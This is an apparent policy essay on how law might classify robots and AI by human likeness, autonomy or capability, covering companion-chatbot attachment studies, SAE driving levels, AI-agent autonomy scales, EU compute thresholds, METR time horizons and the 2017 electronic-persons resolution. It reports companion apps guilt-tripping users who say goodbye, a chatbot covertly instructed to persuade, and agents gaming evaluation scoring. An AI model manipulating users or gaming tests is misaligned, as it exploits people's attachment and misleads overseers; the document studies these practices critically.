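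Evidence about the people most at risk is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and linked sustained use to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 people in the first survey took part in the second, about a year later, and they had chosen to use the app rather than being assigned to it. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed adolescents and their parents two chatbot styles, one "relational" and one open about being a machine. The adolescents found the relational chatbot more human-like, trustworthy and emotionally close, but no more helpful. Those who preferred it had more stress and anxiety and worse relationships with family and friends, but the study leaves open whether the relational style makes them worse off.

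### Telling people that it is a machine

In nearly all of these trials, the participants knew they were talking to an AI, and those who became attached did so anyway. A duty to disclose that fact would therefore probably do little to prevent attachment, and most experiments that test disclosure directly support this conclusion.

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 students in Germany exchange answers to personal questions with a partner. The partner's answers came either from real people or from a language model playing invented students. When participants believed they were talking to a person, the model's answers to the more intimate questions made them feel closer than the real people's answers did (4.48 against 3.85). Telling participants that the partner was an AI lowered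 average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, a small effect. Participants who were told this still felt about one point closer to the AI at the end than at the start.

*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) summarizes an early experiment by Luo and colleagues in which customers bought over 79% less often when the seller disclosed that it was an AI.

Labelling a chatbot as AI did not make it less politically persuasive in one experiment. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot instructed to win them over and conceal that aim. One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label of the EU's design before and during the chat, and a third saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions. Participants moved towards the chatbot's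 position by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, 13.1 with the label alone, and 6.3 with the label and the instructions.

The simplest explanation for the label's failure is that participants already knew they were chatting with an AI. Between 98% and 99% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, knew that they had been. Luo's customers may not have known, which would explain why the two results differ. If so, a duty to identify the machine is most useful where people could mistake it for a human, as on the telephone, and becomes less useful as they learn to recognize AI for themselves.

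Disclosing purpose seems to work better. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an interface that exposed a chatbot's manipulative tactics greatly reduced participants' belief in its good intentions (d = −0.84). But general trust in AI fell among all participants, including those who did not see the tactics until afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also caution that they chose issues on which chatbots were already persuasive, that the effect may fade as people get used to such notices, and that a notice of purpose depends on the honesty of the company that writes it.

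### Which features matter

A law that uses human resemblance as a trigger has to name the features that count, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The evidence that human likeness affects people is weakest for faces. SAM's avatar did not even make SAM seem more human, and the large chatbot experiments used no face beyond an emoji.

*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* cites several experiments in which a voice made a system seem more human and more trustworthy than text alone. It also describes a customer-service chatbot that people trusted more when it called itself "I" and paused before replying. But the trial by Fang and colleagues found that voice did not increase dependence when people spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, so a definition limited to speaking machines would miss the text chatbots that people also become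 attached to.

When Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model with access to their earlier chats, attachment hardly changed, although participants noticed the memory. This is surprising because *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which offers design guidance on teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, warns that remembering personal details can deepen an emotional bond. Participants also found warm models without memory more personalized than cold ones, so a companion may not need a record of its user to seem to know them.

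The best-supported effects come from emotional and self-revealing language. Warmth made Kadambi's chatbot seem human, and relationship-seeking language produced attachment in the British trial. Kleinert and colleagues found that participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more about themselves. The AI disclosed more than the human partners did, although its life story was invented.

Companies also use such language to keep people from leaving. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit in which five of six major companion apps answered a user's goodbye with emotional pressure, such as guilt or fear of missing out. The experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested such messages, including "I exist solely for you, remember?" According to the review, they kept users engaged longer.

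Users' own accounts are a poor guide to which features affect them. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked 1,100 people in ten countries what had made a chatbot seem human or not. Conversation flow came first (32%), followed by understanding of the user's perspective (24%) and response speed (23%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth, which had a strong effect when Kadambi and colleagues varied it. A legal definition based on what users notice would cover every fluent chatbot and could leave out warmth, the feature with the best evidence of an effect.

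### What lawmakers can infer

The trials give lawmakers grounds to treat relationship-seeking language as a hazard in itself. It made ordinary adults more attached to a system they knew was a machine, though they did not find it more useful. Richards and Smart could still object that the average effects are small, that no one's measured well-being suffered within a month, and that the law should wait for proof of harm. This is a reasonable objection to a ban but a weaker one to light duties, such as a rule against guilt-tripping users who say goodbye, especially since the trials mostly studied healthy adults for a few minutes a day, not lonely teenagers for hours.

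People's trust in a machine followed its apparent competence more closely than its human likeness, so human likeness is a much poorer sign that they will trust it too far. A lawmaker worried about patients who believe a medical chatbot should therefore look first at how accurate it is and how its maker advertises it. People were less lonely after two weeks without their productivity tools, which suggests that a plain, machine-like manner does not make a product safe.

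The experiments also give little support for duties that grow with resemblance, because moderately warm models produced more attachment than very warm ones. There is even less evidence about physical robots that look like people, since the long trials all used chatbots. A category limited to products sold as companions would leave out most of the relevant use. In the British trial, a third of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

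## Can autonomy and capability be measured well enough to write into law?

If lawmakers classify machines by autonomy or capability instead of human resemblance, they need a measure that leads two officials examining the same machine to the same answer.

### How lawmakers have defined autonomy

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) defines a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and implement them "independently of external control or influence". Read literally, this excludes practically every robot, since programmers influence everything a robot does and its owner can usually switch it off. The Parliament presumably meant something looser, because it also treated autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on how sophisticated the robot's interaction with its environment is. But sophistication is closer to capability than to autonomy. A warehouse robot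 that recognizes a thousand kinds of parcel is more sophisticated than one that follows a painted line, yet both may run all night without human intervention.

The AI Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" sets only a minimum threshold for what counts as an AI system. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system meets it if it is designed to have "some reasonable degree of independence of actions". A program that responds only when someone types in a question still qualifies if nobody specified its exact answer. The threshold excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand, such as a remotely driven excavator.

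This threshold is so low that it excludes few machines. The hotel greeter with its six recordings probably meets it, since no one presses a button when a guest walks in. The greeter falls outside the Act because an AI system must also infer how to generate its outputs, and the greeter only follows rules that people wrote. The European Commission advises providers to consider a system's level of autonomy when they plan human oversight, but offers no scale for measuring it. Its guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the definition.

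### The driving levels

Carmakers and regulators have a scale for driving automation, which SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued in 2014. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), divides driving into steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and reacting to events. A feature's level depends on how its maker splits these jobs between the person and the system, who must respond when something fails, and whether the feature works only in certain conditions.

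| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road | Copes with a failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | No set limits |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when needed | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | No set limits |

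A Level 0 car may still brake automatically in an emergency, because the scale doesn't count momentary interventions. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, as adaptive cruise control does by keeping a set distance from the car ahead. At Level 2 it controls both while the driver supervises. A Level 3 system might drive through a motorway traffic jam without supervision, but the person has to take over when the car alerts them or when something obvious breaks. At Level 4 the car handles its own failures, for instance by pulling onto the hard shoulder and turning on its hazard lights, so the person can sleep. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system can drive, as long as an ordinary driver could manage the conditions.

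The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most to lawyers. An early summary chart from SAE International divided the scale there by whether the human or the system monitors the driving environment. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, gives users the rule: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." At Level 2 and below, there is always a human driver whom the law can hold to a driver's duties. Some American states have defined "autonomous" vehicles as roughly those at Level 3 and above.

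SAE International states that no complete set of tests could verify a car's level of driving automation, and that the manufacturer assigns the level according to the car's design and the manufacturer's instructions to users. A person who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving still has the job of taking over, and a Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 even with a test driver watching the road. Two cars could therefore behave identically on the same motorway and have different levels because their makers expect different things of the person in the driver's seat.

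A carmaker can keep a feature at Level 2 by telling drivers to keep watching the road, even if drivers predictably stop watching, as some have before fatal crashes. But a maker that sells a feature as Level 3 has promised that its system will watch the road, and a law can hold it to that promise without testing the system.

SAE International also warns against reading the levels as a ranking, since Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3. It avoids the word "autonomous", partly because in law autonomy means self-government, and even the most advanced driving systems obey their users' commands. The Parliament's definition requires independence from outside control, which SAE does not think any car has.

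### A scale for AI agents

An AI agent is software built on one or more AI models that takes actions, such as browsing websites or running code. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents on five levels by the role left to the user. It illustrates every level with the same agent and the same request, to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

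At Level 1 the user is an operator. He plans the research and does the searching, while the agent suggests search terms and summarizes reports on demand. At Level 2 he is a collaborator, who edits the agent's plan, splits the work with it and can take over any task. At Level 3 he is a consultant. The agent leads and asks him his preferences, and he can pause it or ask for changes but cannot do its work himself. At Level 4 he is an approver, and the agent contacts him only when it needs something like a password or his approval of an important decision. At Level 5 he is an observer, who can read a log of the agent's actions and switch it off.

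The model and its tools stay the same throughout, so Feng and colleagues conclude that the developer decides how autonomous an agent is, and that autonomy does not have to rise with capability. An older scale, by Morris and colleagues, links the two more closely. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several such scales, shows how easily a lawmaker could confuse the scales. On Morris's scale the AI is the "consultant" and acts only when a person calls on it, while on Feng's the user is the "consultant" and the agent is in charge. A statute that used the word without saying who consults whom could mean either.

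Companies could apply the scale now. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for classifying agents that organizations build for themselves, adopts Feng's levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit its agent and evidence of how it behaves to an outside body, which would certify the highest level at which the agent may operate.

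The outside body would then need a way to check the level. Feng and colleagues suggest first giving the agent a set of tasks with no user involved. If it reaches a target score, it counts as Level 5. If not, the testers add approvals, then advice, then more hands-on help until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines the level. This works for a competent agent that stops to ask permission. But an incompetent agent that never asks, probably the kind a regulator would worry about most, would fail alone and be given a lower level, even though nobody would be supervising it in use.

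### Settings, domains and tools

A machine's level of autonomy can change from one minute to the next, even when the levels are well defined. SAE International describes a single car that offers cruise control at Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automatic valet parking at Level 4, and that the owner can also drive at Level 0. The levels therefore apply to features rather than vehicles. In Feng's example, the user of a Level 4 agent decides before it starts which actions will need his approval.

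A law could classify a product by the highest level it offers or by the level in use when something went wrong. The highest level makes more sense for safety duties, since the maker should test everything it sells, while the level in use makes more sense for liability. A court would then need a record of which feature was on, such as one from the "black box" that the European Parliament recommended for advanced robots.

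An agent's autonomy setting can also matter less than it appears to. Feng and colleagues judge that an agent that can earn money by itself poses similar risks to one that needs a single click of approval to do so. They also worry that bored users will approve whatever they see.

A system can also reach a high autonomy level because its domain is small. Airport shuttles that run on fixed, enclosed tracks have been Level 4 systems for decades because nothing gets in their way. A Level 3 feature that drives on open roads in the rain has a much harder job, despite its lower level. Feng gives a similar example of an agent that runs all day in the background without supervision but can use only a calculator. Its autonomy is high, but it can do almost nothing. SAE International therefore describes a feature by both its level and its operating conditions, such as road types, speeds and weather. A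 statute about "Level 4 vehicles" that left out the conditions would treat the airport shuttle like a driverless taxi in city traffic.

An agent's autonomy also depends on its tools and permissions. Suppose a company uses an assistant to draft emails, and someone in accounts connects it to the company's bank. The model is the same, but it now makes decisions that it could not make before. Under Feng's proposal, a new tool or working environment would invalidate the agent's certificate, and the developer would have to renew it. This is sensible, but it means that a legal category based on autonomy has to apply to the agent as someone has set it up, and that person may be a customer who has never heard of the certificate.

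### Training compute as a trigger

Capability looks easier to measure than autonomy, and the EU's AI Act sets a numerical threshold for it. Under the Act, a general-purpose model with "high impact capabilities" has "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its provider. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or ten trillion trillion. This number is a proxy for capability, and the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on its capabilities or impact.

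Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) the model reads, or about 2.4 trillion operations per token for this model. At that rate, it would cross the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 4 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training it took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold, which corresponds to almost 16 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's estimates for other models are 2.1 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4, about twice the threshold, and 4.6 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, or 46 times the threshold.

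The great advantage of training compute is that a developer can calculate it from its own records, even before training begins. Outsiders have to estimate it. Around mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 published models at or above the threshold and 22 more that it could not confidently place below it. For some models it inferred the compute from test scores. When it checked this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For one version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴ and the estimate was 1.5 × 10²⁵, so a regulator who relied on test scores would have wrongly placed the model above the threshold.

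A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year for how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Even at the slowest rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take fewer than 4 × 10²³ in 2026. Meanwhile, developers use far more compute to train their largest models. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

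These two trends have led people to opposite conclusions. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. *The Closing Window* argues that the threshold must come down if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute. Which side is right depends on the purpose of the category. The threshold needs to rise over time if the rule is meant to single out the most advanced models of the day, but fall if it is meant to catch every model that could, say, help someone build a weapon.

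The Commission can change the threshold on its own authority. An internal note listed reviewing it among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were due to cross the threshold within months.

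Developers can also stay under the threshold without giving up capability. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified, including fine-tuning (further training) of a smaller existing model and letting a model use much more computing power when it answers. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Extra computing power at the answering stage makes "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 better at hard problems, but none of the compute thresholds reviewed in *Beyond Training* attached any duty to it. So training compute, though easy to check, is increasingly poor evidence of what a model can do.

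### Testing what a model can do

The alternative is to test the model. The AI Act already lets officials establish high-impact capabilities with benchmarks and other technical tools. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

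The best-known capability measure, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, gives an idea of the work involved. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the "50% time horizon" is the length of task, in hours of a skilled human's time, at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then has the agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve of roughly the form

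p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time, h is the horizon and b describes how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When t equals h, p is one half. If b were 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Evaluators have to choose the software that gives the model its tools, adjust it to prevent spurious failures, and check whether the agent gamed the scoring. The result therefore depends partly on their skill, and a maker who wanted a low score could give the model poor tools.

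AI models have improved so quickly that existing tests can no longer measure the most capable ones precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had set a threshold of eight hours, a regulator could not have shown at that confidence level that Opus 4.6 exceeded it, even though the best estimate was about four hours above it. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

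The shortage of long tasks explains much of this. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's set were eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for only five of those (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the speed of progress barely changed under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

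A forecaster can use the measure to show that AI is improving quickly even if every figure is off by the same factor, but a legal threshold requires each figure to be accurate.

METR extended its tests in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker where success takes judgment. METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A regulator would have to decide whether a danger more closely resembles tasks whose success is easy to verify or tasks that take judgment. Breaking into a computer system is closer to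 the first kind, on which models do best, because it is usually clear whether the attempt has worked.

METR stresses that a "time horizon" does not measure how long an agent can act alone, although the name could lead lawmakers to read it that way. An agent with a twelve-hour horizon may need much less time than a person for the same task, and its developer may still make it ask permission at every step.

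### Who could have prevented the harm, and how bad it was

When it discussed liability in 2017, the European Parliament tied autonomy to whether any human could have foreseen and avoided a robot's harmful act. That link is a good reason to care about autonomy, because a court can use the division of work between a person and a machine to determine who had the chance to step in. The division is much less useful for judging the size of the damage.

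Suppose a car hits a pedestrian at 50 kilometres an hour. If a Level 2 feature was on, the driver should have been watching and could perhaps have braked. If it was a Level 3 feature, a court would ask whether the car told the person to take over, and how much time it allowed. At Level 4, the maker may have allowed the person to sleep, so the court would look at the company that built or ran the system. The pedestrian's injuries are the same in each case. A more autonomous feature can even be less dangerous, since a Level 4 parking feature that drives slowly around a garage is less likely to kill someone than Level 1 cruise control on a motorway.

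The second example, an agent that pays a company's invoices, is less clear-cut. A fraudster sends a false invoice for €4,000 and the agent pays it. If the agent works at Feng's Level 4 and the company requires approval for payments, a manager had a chance to stop the payment. At Level 5 no one did, and responsibility moves towards whoever chose that setting or sold the agent. So far this is like the car, because the company loses €4,000 either way. But the fraudster can send another invoice the next day. A manager who notices the first one stops the rest, while an unsupervised agent may pay one every day for a month, at a cost of €120,000. Autonomy increases the harm here because it determines how long a mistake goes on. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about errors that compound when no user intervenes.

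The manager may also be unable to intervene in practice. If the agent sends him 200 approval requests every morning, he will probably approve them without reading them, and the autonomy level will describe a safeguard that the company does not have. A court would have to find out how many requests he received and what the agent told him about each. A cap on the agent's total monthly payments would limit the loss at either level, and an official could check the cap without measuring autonomy.

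## What did the EU's electronic-persons proposal classify by, and why was it dropped?

The European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robots and AI in January 2015. Mady Delvaux, a centre-left member from Luxembourg, was responsible for the committee's text. Parliament published her draft report on 31 May 2016 and adopted a revised version, the *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, on 16 February 2017. It was a request for legislation, which the Commission could refuse if it gave reasons, according to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017).

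### Androids in the preamble, autonomy in the category

The resolution opens with Frankenstein's monster, the myth of Pygmalion, Prague's Golem and Karel Čapek, the Czech writer whose play introduced the word "robot". According to recital A, the first of the lettered reasons that precede the operative paragraphs, people have long dreamed of building intelligent machines, "more often than not androids with human features". Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal, proposed deleting the recital in committee (Parltrack, *Activities of Kaja KALLAS related to 2015/2103(INL)*), but it stayed.

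The European Parliament's argument for a new legal category starts from what robots do, and no step in it involves a face, a voice or a human-shaped body. In recital Z, the Parliament observed that robots can learn from experience and take "quasi-independent decisions". Recital AA adds the definition of autonomy quoted earlier, which requires independence from "external control or influence". In recital AB, the Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous robots are, the less they are simple tools in someone else's hands, and that this casts doubt on the ordinary liability rules. In recital AC, it raised the possibility of a new category "with its own specific features and implications".

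Paragraph 1 lists the characteristics of a "smart robot" that the Commission should consider when it writes a definition:

- It gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its surroundings, and analyses those data.
- It learns from experience and interaction (this one is optional).
- It has at least a minor physical support.
- It adapts its behaviour to its environment.
- It is not alive in the biological sense.

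A harmless robot vacuum cleaner meets all of these criteria, except perhaps the optional one. The silicone hotel greeter has a face but probably does not meet them, because it plays the same six messages whatever happens around it. The definition would also have left out the remotely driven excavator, which can kill someone. It is unclear whether software would have qualified. An agent that pays invoices runs on a computer, but it would be strange to call a rented server its body.

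Electronic persons were to be a smaller group within this group. In paragraph 59(f), the Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status for "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots", which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. It did not say how to measure sophistication. It also suggested "possibly" applying electronic personality wherever robots make autonomous decisions or otherwise deal independently with third parties. Taken literally, that could include a robot vacuum cleaner that trips a visitor. The clause therefore set both a very high and a very low threshold of autonomy, and a legislator would have had to choose between them.

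The Parliament dealt with human resemblance as a matter of safety and disclosure, not as a test of which robots might become persons. In paragraph 3 it asked for special attention to emotional connections between people and robots, particularly for children, the elderly and people with disabilities. An annexed model licence for designers would have required robots to be identifiable as robots when they interact with people.

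### Insurance, funds and a register

Electronic personality was the last of six options in paragraph 59. The other five dealt with money and records. To see how they work together, suppose a courier company's delivery robot swerves into a shop and breaks €30,000 worth of glassware.

Under option (a), the maker or owner would have had to insure the robot, as car owners do. The Parliament noted that car insurance covers human acts and failures, whereas robot insurance should take account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible. Option (b) was a compensation fund, which would pay if there was no insurance but could also serve other purposes. Option (d) left open whether there should be one fund for all smart autonomous robots or one for each category, and whether contributors should pay once when the robot went on sale or throughout its life.

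Option (c) would have let a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user benefit from limited liability if they contributed to the fund or jointly bought insurance. If the limit were €20,000, the shop would bear €10,000 of its loss. Under option (e), each robot would have a registration number in an EU register, where the shopkeeper could look up the fund, its limits for property damage and the names of its contributors.

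Option (f) would have let the shopkeeper claim against the robot itself, but this would change little because the money would come from the same insurance policy or fund. The first five options work without the sixth, and they already supply much of what makes a company useful as a separate person: a pot of money, an entry in a register and a limit on what its backers can lose.

The Parliament sought to protect injured people from that limit. In paragraph 52 it asked that, except in cases of property damage, the law not restrict a victim's compensation merely because a machine had caused the harm. A pedestrian with a broken leg, for example, could still have claimed full compensation.

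### What changed between the draft and the resolution

The 2016 draft went much further towards treating the robot as a party in its own right.

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability rules | Autonomy makes them insufficient | Autonomy raises doubts about whether they are sufficient |
| Purpose of new rules | To hold a machine partly or entirely responsible | To clarify the liability of "various actors" |
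| Effect of greater autonomy | Lowers other parties' responsibility | Raises the trainer's responsibility |
| Electronic persons | Have "specific rights and obligations" | Must make good the damage they cause; a status only "in the long run" |
| The robot's fund | Could also take investments, donations and payments for the robot's services | No mention of these |
| Basis of liability | Strict liability as a rule | The Commission should choose between strict liability and "risk management" |

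Under the risk management approach, the person liable is whoever was able to minimize the risk and deal with its consequences, whether or not that person was careless.

The change in how autonomy affects responsibility matters most for classification. Suppose a hospital buys a robot to carry medicines and spends a year teaching it the building, and the robot then takes a short cut it worked out for itself and hits a patient. Under paragraph 28 of the draft, the robot's autonomy would reduce the responsibility of other parties, such as the manufacturer, while its long training would increase that of its "teacher", the hospital. Some responsibility would be left over, and it would most naturally fall to the electronic person. Under paragraph 56 of the resolution, greater autonomy and longer training both increase the trainer's responsibility, and for the time being a human, not the robot, must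 be responsible for the harm.

Paragraph 56 is still hard to apply. The Parliament did not define "trainer", which could mean the company that built the robot's software or the porter who showed it round. It also warned against confusing skills that come from training with skills a robot teaches itself, and the hospital could say that the robot taught itself the short cut. Liability was to be proportional both to the instructions given to the robot and to its degree of autonomy, although a robot with more instructions usually has less autonomy.

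Some of the changes follow amendments by Kallas. She proposed replacing the draft's statement that the ordinary rules were insufficient with the question of whether they were sufficient, and the final recital AB is worded as that question. The resolution also includes her wording that insurance should take into account "all potential responsibilities in the chain". But she failed to turn the electronic-person clause into a neutral request to assess the advantages and disadvantages of a legal status for autonomous robots.

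### Three different vote counts

Reports of the vote on 16 February 2017 give different counts. EU Reporter and the press release that the European Parliament (2017) issued that afternoon give 396 in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions. The Parliament's Legislative Observatory, an online record of its procedures, gives 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions. Genethique's *Delvaux report adopted* (2017) gives 313 to 285 with 20 abstentions.

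The reported counts probably differ because members voted several times. Parltrack, a site that republishes parliamentary data, lists separate roll calls on individual recitals and amendments before the one on the whole resolution. An analysis on PubAffairs Bruxelles reports that 51% of members supported a long-run legal status for robots and 46% opposed it, while 74% supported new rules on who is liable for what autonomous robots do. The first two percentages match Genethique's count of 313 to 285 out of 618 votes, and the third matches the Observatory's count of 451 out of 609. So the resolution as a whole almost certainly passed by 396 to 123, the electronic-person clause probably survived by only 313 to 285, and the Observatory seems to have recorded the vote on liability rules by mistake.

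The small majority for electronic persons did not follow party lines. PubAffairs Bruxelles reports that the Greens, the liberals, the conservatives, the far right and Italy's centre-left Democrats voted against the idea. The main centre-right group mostly supported it, but its Croatian, Czech, Dutch and Spanish members and about half of Germany's Christian Democrats did not.

### Objections to the idea of a robot person

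Much of the opposition concerned the word "person". In the plenary debate, recorded in the European Parliament's *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok* (2017), the Czech liberal Dita Charanzová rejected creating electronic persons because "robots are not humans", and called any other view "pure science fiction". Branislav Škripek, a Slovak conservative, said in his explanation of vote that human rights belong only to human beings (European Parliament, *Ρυθμίσεις αστικού δικαίου στον τομέα της ρομποτικής*, 2017).

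Supporters agreed with critics that robots are not people. Delvaux said so when opening the debate, and added that nobody intended to equate the two. Andrejs Mamikins, a Latvian social democrat, defended electronic-person status as a way to compensate victims when human responsibility "cannot be fully attributed". His argument is about insurance and evidence, so pointing out that a robot is not human does not answer it.

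Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, made the most detailed case against the draft in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), a study for the same committee. She attributed the proposal to a fanciful picture of robots from novels and films, in which a robot, particularly a humanoid one, is humanity's "alter ego". This is close to the android fallacy. But she also noticed that the draft did not link personality to consciousness, and that its purpose was to make someone or something liable. She approved its definition of autonomy but objected to the words "or influence", because an autonomous robot makes its decisions in response to outside influences. Her remark about science fiction may be right about some of the proposal's supporters, but it doesn't describe the draft's condition for granting personality.

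Nevejans's other arguments do not rely on human likeness. She told the Parliament that if a human being acts for the electronic person, as directors do for a company, the elaborate legal mechanism would serve no purpose. If nobody does, a machine with no will of its own would have to take part in legal life, which she thought impossible for the foreseeable future.

The second half of the dilemma is stronger than the first. Companies are useful even though they have people behind them, because they keep one set of assets separate from another. So the first half depends on the further claim that separate assets would do nothing for victims of robots that insurance could not do. Nevejans made this claim too, and preferred compulsory insurance, perhaps with a fund. In effect, she accepted options (a) to (e) and rejected (f).

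Nevejans also worried about the rights robots might gain, asking whether a farm robot could demand leave, or a care robot a salary before it looked after an elderly patient. The draft gave some reason for this worry by referring to "specific rights and obligations" and suggesting that people might pay robots for their services. The final resolution gives much less reason for it. An electronic person that had to pay damages would need the right to hold money and defend itself in court, but companies have those rights without being entitled to leave.

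In April 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter against paragraph 59(f). Nevejans was among its initiators. The signatories argued that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do and had been influenced too much by science fiction. They also rejected three legal models for robot personhood. Under the first, robots would have the same legal status as human beings, and the signatories argued that this would give them human rights, such as a right to dignity, that would conflict with the rights of real people. The company model would not fit because a company has people who represent and direct it. A trust, in which one person manages property for the benefit of another, would still need a human trustee and would not solve the problem of liability.

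The first of these arguments is sound, but the Parliament had not proposed that model. The company argument describes the robot under existing law. If legislators created electronic persons, they could require each one to have a human representative, as they do for companies. The signatories would then have to rely on Nevejans's point that the result would be useless.

### Electronic persons as liability shields

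Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised a different objection in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They accepted that the law can make almost anything a legal person, whether or not it resembles a human being, but they worried that people would use electronic persons to escape their own responsibilities. One of their precedents was the International Tin Council, which governments set up to support the price of tin. After it ran out of money in 1985, its creditors could not recover their losses from the member states in the English courts because the Council was a separate legal person.

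Suppose the courier company owns 500 delivery robots and registers each as an electronic person with a €20,000 fund. One of them starts a fire that destroys €400,000 of a neighbour's stock. If the robots are ordinary property and the company is liable, the neighbour can claim the full loss from all the company's assets. If only the robot is liable, the neighbour gets €20,000, or 5% of the loss, and can't claim any of the almost €10 million in the other 499 funds.

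Paragraph 52 would not help, because the loss is to property. Option (c), which limits the liability of those who contribute to a fund, could produce the same shortfall without creating electronic persons. Critics who concentrated on paragraph 59(f) did not challenge this less conspicuous limit on liability.

Using autonomy as the trigger for legal status makes the problem worse. Feng and colleagues showed with their research agent that a developer can change how autonomous a system is without changing the model or its tools. If only highly autonomous machines could become electronic persons, a company could limit its liability by removing the employee who approves the machine's decisions, so the law would encourage it to give up a safeguard. This objection applies however carefully a legislator defines autonomy.

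This is not an objection to every legal use of autonomy. A rule that made the operator owe more, or insure for more, when no one supervises the machine would have the opposite effect on the company. Paragraph 56 of the 2017 resolution took a step in that direction, but paragraph 59(f) kept an electronic-person status that could undo it.

### The case for electronic persons

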